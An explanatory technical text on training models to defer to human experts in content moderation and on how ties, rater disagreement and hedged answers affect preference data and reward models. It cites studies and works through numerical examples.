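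Wrong labels can also mislead learning to defer. When an expert reads the slang correctly but the stored label is wrong, the training data counts the expert's answer as an error. The model then learns that experts are bad at slang. To get this row right, the team needs labels from people who understand the phrase.

Imitation does have a use for posts under the guideline's RULES code. The expert's ruling determines the correct answer for these posts, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model would have been more accurate. The escalation log is probably the best record of what such posts look like.

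### A loss with "defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together by adding one output. For the moderation team, the softmax would spread probability over "allowed", "forbidden" and "defer", and the model would do whatever gets the most. The loss for one post is

−log p(correct label) − [expert was right] × log p(defer),

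where the bracket equals 1 if the expert's answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term applies only to posts the expert got right, and it falls as the model puts more probability on "defer". Suppose a post is forbidden and the model outputs 0.5 for "forbidden", 0.1 for "allowed" and 0.4 for "defer". If the expert was right, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. If the expert was wrong, the loss is 0.69, and the model could lower it by moving probability from "defer" to "forbidden".

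Over many similar posts, these pulls balance out. If the expert's accuracy is e, then at the lowest loss each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + e, and the output for "defer" is e divided by 1 + e. If 60% of the posts with a specialist term are forbidden, the model outputs 0.31 for "forbidden", 0.21 for "allowed" and 0.49 for "defer", so it hands them over. The model's confidence that such a post is forbidden is 60%, not 31%, and the team gets it by dividing 0.31 by the sum of the two label outputs.

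This version leaves out the fee for a review. On blurred images, "defer" would tie with the more likely label at 0.35, and Mozannar and Sontag's rule is to defer in a tie. Their more general loss can include the fee. It multiplies the negative logarithm of each option's output by a weight, which is the largest penalty for any option minus the penalty for that option. The penalty is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, while deferring has a penalty of 0.25 if the expert is right and 1.25 if not.

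| Output | Weight if the expert was right | Weight if the expert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 1.25 |
| Wrong label | 0 | 0.25 |
| Defer | 0.75 | 0 |

With these weights, the output for "defer" on a blurred image drops to 0.25, below the 0.40 for the more likely label, so the model labels the image itself. On specialist terms, "defer" still has the higher output, 0.41 to 0.35, so the model defers.

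Mozannar and Sontag also add a setting, α, that shrinks the first term on posts the expert got right. At α = 0, the classifier learns to label only the posts the expert got wrong. This can help when the classifier is too simple to learn to label every post well.

### What consistency promises

The team wants to minimize the total number of errors and reviews. That total changes only when a decision flips, and then it jumps, so its slope can't guide training. The team therefore trains with a smooth substitute, such as the loss above. Researchers call a substitute consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the original total.

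Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss has this guarantee when the model is flexible enough to represent any decision rule and has as much data as it needs. They also show that the earlier approach of Madras and colleagues lacks the guarantee when extended to more than two classes. In their image experiments, that approach never deferred, because the classifier's training loss fell toward zero while the expert's stayed constant.

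Consistency in this sense guarantees little about real models, because they can't represent every rule. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a case that a pair of linear models could solve without error. The expert is always right on one side of a straight line, and on the other side a second straight line perfectly separates the two labels. Yet the existing methods they tried, including the 2020 loss, failed to find a good pair.

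The formula suggests one reason. For a post that the expert got right, the 2020 loss asks for a high probability on the correct label and also on "defer". Both can't be near 1, so the loss never falls below 1.39, its value when each gets half. A model that puts everything on "defer", which is sensible for a post it will never have to decide, gets an infinite loss. The repaired loss adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm:

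−2 log( p(correct label) + [expert was right] × p(defer) ).

This loss is zero when all the probability is on the correct label, on "defer", or split between them, so the classifier no longer has to learn to label posts it will hand over. If a perfect pair exists within a suitable family of models, such as linear ones, minimizing this loss finds it.

Training may still not reach that minimum. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair of straight lines that does noticeably better than chance, even when a perfect pair exists.

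They left open whether the repaired loss also keeps the original kind of consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it does in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). They also found losses with both guarantees when the cost includes a review fee. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantees to settings with several experts.

A team that already has a good classifier may want to keep it fixed and train only the part that routes posts. According to Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, such routers tend to favor whichever expert is best on most items. They designed loss functions to correct this. In moderation, the overlooked expert would be someone like the only speaker of a regional dialect, who is badly needed on a small number of posts.

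### How much joint training gains

Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with a two-step method that trains a classifier, trains another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Both methods are designed to learn the same decision rule, so the comparison tests whether training the parts together improves the results.

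On small photos from ten classes, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average than the two-step method. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was much larger, at 70.1% against 62.3%. The gap almost disappeared on the task closest to the moderation team's work, which used 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. With a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% and the two-step method 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

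Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, where they prove that the most the two-step method can lose shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the deferral rule. A flexible classifier can learn the whole task, so it doesn't need to specialize in what the expert gets wrong. The two-step method also makes better use of scarce expert answers, because the classifier can learn from every labeled post and only the deferral rule is limited to the few that an expert saw. The two-step method is probably good enough for a moderation team that adapts a large language model.

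Adding a fair reviewer to a biased classifier can apparently make the combined system less fair, depending on which tweets the classifier keeps. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two-step method combined them, the gap rose to 0.449. Joint training did not reduce it significantly.

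### Expert answers exist only where someone escalated

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) notes that all these methods assume the training set contains inputs, true labels and expert answers together. But the moderation team has expert answers only for posts that a labeler chose to escalate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields where it occurs.

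With 1,000 posts of each kind in the table, experts see 800 with blurred images, 700 with specialist terms, 600 with loan offers and 50 with slang. Only 2% of their 2,150 answers concern slang, although an expert helps as much with slang as with specialist terms.

The 50 escalated posts may also be unrepresentative. Suppose labelers mostly escalate slang posts that also contain an openly suspicious phrase. The phrase helps the model too, so the model is right on 40 of the 50, or 80%. If experts are right on 95%, handing over slang seems to gain 15 percentage points, which is too little to justify a review. The model is right on only 560 of the 950 posts that nobody escalated, but the team has no way of knowing that.

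A better loss can't fix this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines on the unlabeled cases, so existing deferral methods don't directly apply. The usual corrections require that every kind of item have some chance of getting a label, a condition that *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls positivity. Even then, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, the bias remains if decisions also depended on something the records don't contain. Here that could be a labeler's familiarity with the slang.

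The problem gets worse once the model takes over the queue, because experts then see only the posts it hands over. A system that accepts a model's answer gets no feedback on whether that answer was correct, as in the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). If the model wrongly learns that experts don't help with slang, it stops handing over slang posts and gets no new evidence to correct the error.

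*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar trap. The system it studies pays for one expert's answer at a time while still learning to correct that expert's habitual errors, such as forecasts that are always too high. Early mistakes can make a useful expert look too expensive, and once the system stops asking that expert, it can't discover the mistake. The paper's algorithm therefore favors experts whose value is still uncertain. Unlike a moderation team, it learns the true outcome every time, whether or not it asked an expert.

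### Auditing posts that nobody escalated

The most direct remedy is to send experts a random sample of the posts that labelers did not escalate. If the team audits one in ten, the sample will include about 95 of the 950 slang posts, and the model will be right on about 56 of them. Each audited post stands for ten, so it gets a weight of 10, while each escalated post gets a weight of 1. The model's estimated accuracy on slang is then

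(40 × 1 + 56 × 10) / (50 × 1 + 95 × 10) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%.

Handing over slang posts now gains 35 points instead of 15, which is enough to justify the review. If the team pooled the posts without weights, it would get 96 out of 145, or 66%, because escalated posts would count for too much. The team can also multiply each post's loss by the same weights during training.

Each audited post needs a reliable label as well as one expert's answer, so it takes several reviews. The sample also has to be large enough. With 95 audited slang posts, the accuracy estimate will usually fall between 50% and 70%, and 70% is the highest accuracy at which a review is still worthwhile. If the team audited one post in a hundred, it would see about ten slang posts, and the estimate could easily be off by 30 points.

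The team can audit more posts where it suspects trouble, such as in a community that has just joined the platform, as long as every post has some chance of being selected and the team records that chance. Each audited post's weight is one divided by its chance of selection.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of which expert answers to collect for training. Its algorithm keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data. For each training item, it picks one expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining rules disagree about the expert. Weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability of collecting it keeps the estimate of each rule's error unbiased. On ten datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers, and less than 30% when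 there were more than two classes.

Those savings depend partly on what the method was compared with. Standard training collects an answer from every expert on every item, while the new method collects at most one answer per item, so with 26 experts it needs at most 4% as many answers. The experts were simulated, one for each class, and each was always right on that class and guessed on the others. The method also assumes that the correct labels are already known.

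Large weights make estimates noisy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this noise for a common way of training with missing data. If the system observes an outcome with probability ρ, the part of the variance that comes from the outcome grows by a factor of 1/ρ, which is 10 for an audit of one post in ten. A second part comes from random variation in how many items the system observes, and it remains even if every outcome is the same.

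To illustrate the second part with the slang audit, suppose the model were right on all 950 posts. A random tenth might contain 85 of them or 105, so multiplying by ten would give 850 or 1,050 correct answers out of 950. Dividing by the sum of the drawn posts' weights, as in the calculation above, avoids this error.

Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using an answer available for every item as a reference. They estimate how often a costly option fails when the reference is right and how often it fails when the reference is wrong, then average the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. If the rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option fails 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of the time. The labeler's own answer is a natural reference for a moderation team, but the team would first need correct labels for those posts, which Montreuil and colleagues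 assume are available.

An audit may also show that the team should hand over posts with slang only temporarily. Once the team knows that labelers misread a phrase, it can have dialect speakers relabel the posts, then retrain the model on the new labels. If that raises the model's accuracy on these posts from 60% to 90%, human review is no longer worthwhile.

### Filling in missing expert answers

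Other methods try to infer the missing expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag did this with photos that all had correct labels, though only about a tenth of the training images had expert answers. They trained a model on that tenth to predict when the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions for the rest. They simulated the expert from the answers of real crowdworkers.

The combined system was right on 96.3% of the images, compared with 95.1% for the two-step method. However, it handed over 48% of them, compared with 21%. Mozannar and Sontag charged no fee for handing over an image. At the moderation team's prices, handling 100 images would cost the same as 63 reviews with their system and 40 with the two-step method. A team that pays its experts could therefore pick the wrong method if it compares only accuracy.

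*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) treats each missing answer as a hidden variable. Its method repeatedly estimates what each expert would probably have answered and who should decide each item, then retrains the classifier, the router and its models of the experts on the completed data. The baseline in the table uses only experts whose answers it has. The figures are the system's accuracy, averaged over all possible shares of items left to the classifier.

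| Dataset | Experts | No answers missing | 70% missing, baseline | 70% missing, answers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (CIFAR-100) | 2 simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| Medical images (Chaoyang) | 2 real | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Microscope images (MiceBone) | 8 real | 79.6 | 81.3 | 83.1 |

Inferring the missing answers recovered about half of the loss on both the photos and the medical images. On the microscope images, both methods did better with 70% of the answers missing than with none missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete data, the system settled on the expert who did best on the training images, but that expert did worse on the test images.

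Their system can also limit how much work each expert gets. With no limit, it sent 46% of the medical images to a third expert who was 99% accurate. Sharing the work evenly lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. Nguyen and colleagues consider the even split preferable in practice, since nobody can guarantee that an overworked expert stays accurate.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a method that needs far fewer answers from each expert. A model uses a few of an expert's past answers to predict whether that expert would be right on each remaining item, then fills in the missing answers accordingly. With 100 real answers per expert, the system reached about 89% accuracy on ten classes of photos, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone.

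Ramgolam and colleagues simulated all ten experts and used a small classifier so that it would need help. Each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. When the experts were right on only two classes, the full system scored 3.6 points below the classifier alone, a lighter version scored 0.9 points below, and two simpler methods scored about 12 points below. A perfect deferral rule would have stopped asking such experts. The method also needs clean examples in which an expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on a given type of item. Human moderators are unlikely to provide these, because they may rule differently on the same post a week later.

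*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also trains without correct labels, using several error-prone labels per item. That would suit a team with no reliable labels, but it can't help with the slang posts if everyone who labeled them made the same mistake.

In the experiments with inferred answers, the researchers chose which expert answers would be missing or left it to a random draw. Labelers who escalate leave a different pattern, because they don't escalate posts they wrongly believe they understand. A team could test one of these methods on its audited posts by hiding the experts' answers, having the method infer them from the escalated posts, and comparing the inferred answers with the real ones.

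## Ties and doubts in preference ratings for chat models

Chat models learn much of their behavior from comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Suppose the moderation team also builds a chatbot that explains the platform's rules to users. When a rater is unsure which of two answers is better, that doubt affects how strongly the chatbot comes to favor one over the other. An answer may also express doubt itself, as in "I think that's allowed, but I'm not certain," and the rater's reaction to it affects whether the chatbot learns to tell users when it is unsure.

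### From comparisons to rewards

Teams usually don't train a chatbot on the raters' choices directly. They first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score called its reward, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer that the rater picked, much as for a classifier.

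The usual formula for preference ratings allows only two outcomes, a win for one answer or a win for the other. If a rater thinks the answers are about equal, the team can drop the pair, make the rater pick a winner, count the tie as half a win for each answer, or use a formula with a third outcome. "Unsure" is harder to place because the rater hasn't judged the answers equal, although the lowest level of Llama 2's scale covered both cases.

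### What ties do to the reward gap

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers. A wins 30 times, B wins 10 times, and 60 raters call it a tie.

If the team drops the ties, A wins 30 of 40 comparisons, or 75%, and the best-fitting gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If the raters have to choose and the 60 ties split evenly, A wins 60 to 40, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win for each side also gives 0.41, but doesn't depend on how the forced choices happen to split.

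P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the formula in 1967 to give ties an outcome of their own. They assumed that a rater perceives the difference between two items with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. In their model,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−gap)) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(gap)),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. A larger θ means more ties, and θ = 1 gives back the Bradley-Terry formula. For A to win 30% of the time, θe^(−gap) must be 7/3. For B to win 10%, θe^(gap) must be 9. Dividing the second value by the first gives e^(2 × gap) = 27/7, so the gap is about 0.68.

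The size of the gap matters because it affects how far later training shifts the chatbot toward A. A penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. At the optimum, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/β). The table assumes the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer.

| What happens to the 60 ties | Reward gap | Odds of A to B, β = 1 | Odds of A to B, β = 0.1 |
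|---|---|---|---|
| The team drops them | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 |
| Raters must choose and split evenly | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| The Rao-Kupper model counts them as ties | 0.68 | 2 to 1 | 850 to 1 |

Real training stops well short of odds like 59,000 to 1, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. If the gap is too large, the chatbot almost never gives an answer that most raters found just as good, and training reinforces whatever won over the other 30, which may be only a confident tone. A gap that is too small can leave a bad habit in place. If the chatbot starts out 200 times as likely to give B as A, then at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.41 leaves B more likely, while a gap of 0.68 makes A more likely.

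### Which gap is right

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that, if the Rao-Kupper model describes the raters correctly, forcing a choice shrinks the gap between any two answers with unequal rewards. They assume that raters who would have called a tie choose at random. But in Rao and Kupper's account, a rater below the threshold still has a faint impression in favor of one answer. If the 60 raters followed theirs, they would split about 36 to 24. The total would be 66 to 34, and the ordinary formula would give a gap of 0.66, almost the same as the Rao-Kupper gap. So forced choices do little harm when raters can follow a faint impression, and considerably more when they choose at random.

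Roger Davidson proposed another extension in 1970, in which the ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on the rewards, however many ties there are. Here that ratio is 3 to 1, so the gap is again ln 3, or 1.10, and dropping the ties would not have changed it.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) would argue for a gap of 0.41. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* treats each rating as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer A, so "about equal" means 50%. The 100 ratings then average 60%, which corresponds to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In their experiments, reward models were more accurate when trained on finer scales than on a choice between two answers, and including some tied pairs helped.

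They also suggest putting the numbers in the guideline, so that raters know "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This defines what a rating means, which the other methods have to assume. But raters then have to predict popular opinion. A rater who knows that the more popular answer gets a rule wrong would still have to rate that answer higher.

### Training on ties

A team can also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The implied reward of an answer then depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built versions of DPO on both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. *TODO* (2024) presents another method for three-way preferences and notes that statisticians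 have long used three-way models for football results.

Chen and colleagues had to construct their own tied pairs. They used a language model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed the pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed the tied pair. For a test on summaries, they used as ties the pairs that an earlier DPO model could least tell apart.

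Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly better-scoring answer as the winner, made it do worse. This supports the common practice of leaving such pairs out. The versions with a separate outcome for ties, trained with the tied pairs included, matched the quality of ordinary DPO without ties and stayed closer to the starting model. This makes sense because a tie gives no reason to change the model's odds.

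The difference was much clearer in how the models treated new pairs. With β at 0.1, a translation model trained only on clear pairs recognized 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version recognized 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. On most tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs gave one answer a probability close to 1, although the metric had scored the two almost equally. Dropping posts that labelers marked unsure can make a classifier overconfident in the same way.

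(Both versions used a fixed setting under which equally good answers tie half the time. In the example of 100 comparisons, that setting would give a gap of 0.50 with the Rao-Kupper model and 0.81 with Davidson's. A team therefore can't avoid making an assumption about ties by choosing a formula that includes them.)

### Where human ties come from

Chen and colleagues remarked that guidelines usually exclude ties explicitly, and that no substantial preference dataset contained any at the time. Liu, Ge and Zhu also lacked tied data, so they had Llama 3 and Qwen2 mark ties in an Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553. Liu, Ge and Zhu then trained small chat models on varying mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The larger the share of ties, the more often the Rao-Kupper version beat ordinary DPO, as judged by whichever language model hadn't marked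 the ties.

Two AI labelers that differ by a factor of four on what counts as a tie are an unreliable substitute for people, and much more data on human ties has since become available. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The sets have about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes, and roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each are draws. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, four people rated each pair and could also call a tie.

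*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) set out to capture disagreement among raters. In one of its datasets, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair, but the paper left out the ratings that indicated ties.

The meaning of a human tie is also less clear than it seems. Chatbot Arena ranks models with methods from chess, which treat a tie as evidence that two players are equally strong. Tang and colleagues found that leaving ties out of the rankings improved their predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% on average. They then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the difference in strength between the models had little effect on how likely a tie was.

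Many ties, then, probably come from users who saw two correct answers to an easy question and had no doubt. A reward model can still learn from such a tie, because the two answers deserve similar rewards. But if the moderation team treated ties as a sign of difficulty and trained its chatbot to refer tied questions to a person, the chatbot might well refer some of the easiest ones.

### When raters disagree with each other

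A pair can also end up evenly split because raters hold firm, opposing views. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters favored different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

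Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and noted every likely cause. In the MultiPref sample, the length of the answers contributed to 38% of the disagreements, an underspecified request to 20%, and errors in the answers to only 14%. Some raters want a short answer about gold and silver necklaces while others want a list of six considerations, and collecting more votes won't settle which of them is right.

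Reward models scored one answer well above the other even when raters disagreed or called a tie. One model, trained on the combined scores in HelpSteer2, predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on the better one. The predicted difference was 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large published reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning.

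Small reward gaps did not help identify disputed pairs. For ordinary Bradley-Terry models, the AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority choice didn't help either. On MultiPref, it only made the model less confident, lowering the average probability of the favored answer on agreed pairs from 0.79 to 0.67.

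A model that gives each answer a single reward cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that split the raters evenly, because the gap between the rewards should be small in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards, with a mean and a variance. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference.

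Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

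This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without making the model worse at predicting which answer raters prefer. A related model that predicted the full spread of the 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These modest results are good enough for choosing which pairs to review again, but not for deciding automatically when a chatbot should defer.

The training used human ties. An earlier method that ignored them reached only 0.55 on MultiPref and predicted preferences with 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for the method that used them. The earlier method also ignored the strength of preferences and treated the two rewards as independent, so the ties may not explain the whole difference.

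Language models that judge answers in place of people have a similar problem. In the same study, an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and in 73% of those they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark called WildBench. In 21 of them, models differed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the AI judge always favored complying. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge ruled against that model five times. If the moderation team tuned its chatbot on such a benchmark, asking questions like "Which of your posts do you mean?" would lower its score.

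### Doubt that raters punish

All these cases involve the raters' own doubt or disagreement. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined how raters treat doubt in the answers themselves. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chat models from 2023 and found that the models rarely expressed uncertainty unless told to. Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time.

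To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Models not trained on human preferences used more hedges, such as "I'm not sure", than expressions of certainty. Models with that training showed the reverse pattern.

They then searched four preference datasets for hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Raters disliked doubt, but they did not favor expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common among rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%).

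An open reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias than the raters themselves. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrases. Plain replies got an average reward of 4.03, replies that stressed certainty got 0.82, and hedged replies got −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time.

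The counts from the datasets don't isolate the effect of hedging, because hedged answers may also be worse in other ways. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, chat models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged, so a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject more hedged answers. A test of the hedge itself has to keep the answer the same and change only the wording.

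In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting each answer after either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one, because it is better to have warned the user if the answer is wrong.

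The reward models' scores seldom matched the last part of that ranking. The table shows results on multiple-choice math questions for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time.

| How often the reward model scored | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one | 26.5% | 68.1% |
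| a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, on questions it got right | 100% | 59.9% |
| a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, on questions it got wrong | 100% | 50.8% |

Before the correction, this model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one almost three times out of four. Across all five models and four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. One exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which already scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions.

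Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's penalty for hedging without retraining the model. They averaged its internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. The average penalty almost disappeared, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

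The third row of the table also shows a drawback of the correction. A plain correct answer should beat a hedged correct one, but after the correction it did so only 59.9% of the time. The model no longer penalizes hedging, but its scores on these questions only weakly reflect when hedging is appropriate. The result was better on general knowledge questions, where the corrected model scored the plain correct answer higher 74% of the time on questions it got right and 23% of the time on questions it got wrong.

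The oldest of the five is the open reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Its penalty was the smallest, at 9.4 points, compared with 22.6 to 30.6 for the newer models. The old model is barely better than chance at many of these questions, so it had less accuracy to lose, and the difference doesn't show that the bias has grown. But the bias clearly persists in better reward models. Fein and colleagues did not trace it to particular raters, or train chat models on the corrected rewards to see whether they hedged more sensibly.

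### What to tell raters

An "about equal" button doesn't protect hedged answers, because a rater who dislikes "I think" can be quite sure of that preference and will firmly choose the unhedged answer. A guideline that protects hedged answers doesn't help a rater who can't tell which of two unhedged answers is correct.

The two problems overlap when raters don't know the facts. They may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, much as a Gemini rater without medical training might reward a cardiology answer for its style. Letting raters say "I can't judge this" should therefore also keep them from punishing hedging in some cases, though none of these studies tested that.

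For the moderation team's chatbot, the guideline could look like this:

> Choose ABOUT EQUAL if you understand both answers and neither is better. Choose CAN'T JUDGE if you don't know which answer is correct, and name the subject. Check the facts before you consider the tone. Prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, even if the correct one is hedged. If both are correct, prefer the plain one. If both are wrong, prefer the one that admits doubt.

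A pair marked ABOUT EQUAL goes into training as a tie. A pair marked CAN'T JUDGE goes to someone who knows the subject and stays out of the reward model's training data until that person has answered. If the team merged the two labels, its reward model would learn to give a correct answer and a wrong one the same reward whenever raters couldn't tell which was correct.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty and adding more hedged answers to the data. A team collecting ratings can check whether the rater training works by including pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, where the team already knows whether the answer is correct.

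Even when the ranking is right, the size of the reward gaps determines how sure the chatbot must be before it drops the hedge. Suppose plain wording raises the reward by g when the answer is correct and lowers it by l when the answer is wrong. Plain wording has the higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is above l/(g + l). For a threshold of 75%, l has to be three times g. If raters pick the plain version of a correct answer 60% of the time, g is 0.41. For l to be three times that, about 1.22, they would have to pick the hedged version of a wrong answer about 77% of the time.

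The uncorrected Skywork model gave unhedged wording a higher reward in nearly every case, whether the answer was correct or wrong. A chatbot trained on those rewards would have almost no incentive to hedge, however unsure it was.

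## Teaching a chat model to say it does not know

Before raters compare a chat model's answers, the model usually learns from answers written by labelers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The moderation team's labelers might write several thousand questions about the platform's rules, each with the reply the chatbot should give. A labeler who can't answer one of them may naturally write "I don't know." This trains the chatbot to say that it doesn't know, when the reply was only about what the labeler knew.

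### What the labeler knows and what the model knows

A chat model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Every example a labeler writes falls into one of four cases, but the labeler can't tell which because they can't see what the model learned in pretraining.

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
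| Labeler writes the answer | It learns to use what it knows | It learns to assert things without a basis |
| Labeler writes "I don't know" | It learns to withhold what it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |

A labeler can write a truthful answer and still teach a chatbot a bad habit. Suppose a user asks when the platform banned gambling ads, and the labeler finds the date in an internal log and writes "March 2021". If that date appears nowhere in the pretraining data, the example mostly teaches the chatbot to answer questions about dates with a definite date. Another user asks what a German law requires of online platforms. The labeler doesn't know and writes "I don't know", which teaches the chatbot to say the same even though it could have explained the law.

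Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described how a model that copies a person who knows more than it does will ask for missing information as rarely as that person, which is less often than it should. It then guesses what it doesn't know and sounds as sure as the person did. If the person knows less, the model collects information it doesn't need. The same should apply to handovers, since a model that imitates expert moderators will escalate about as rarely as they do.

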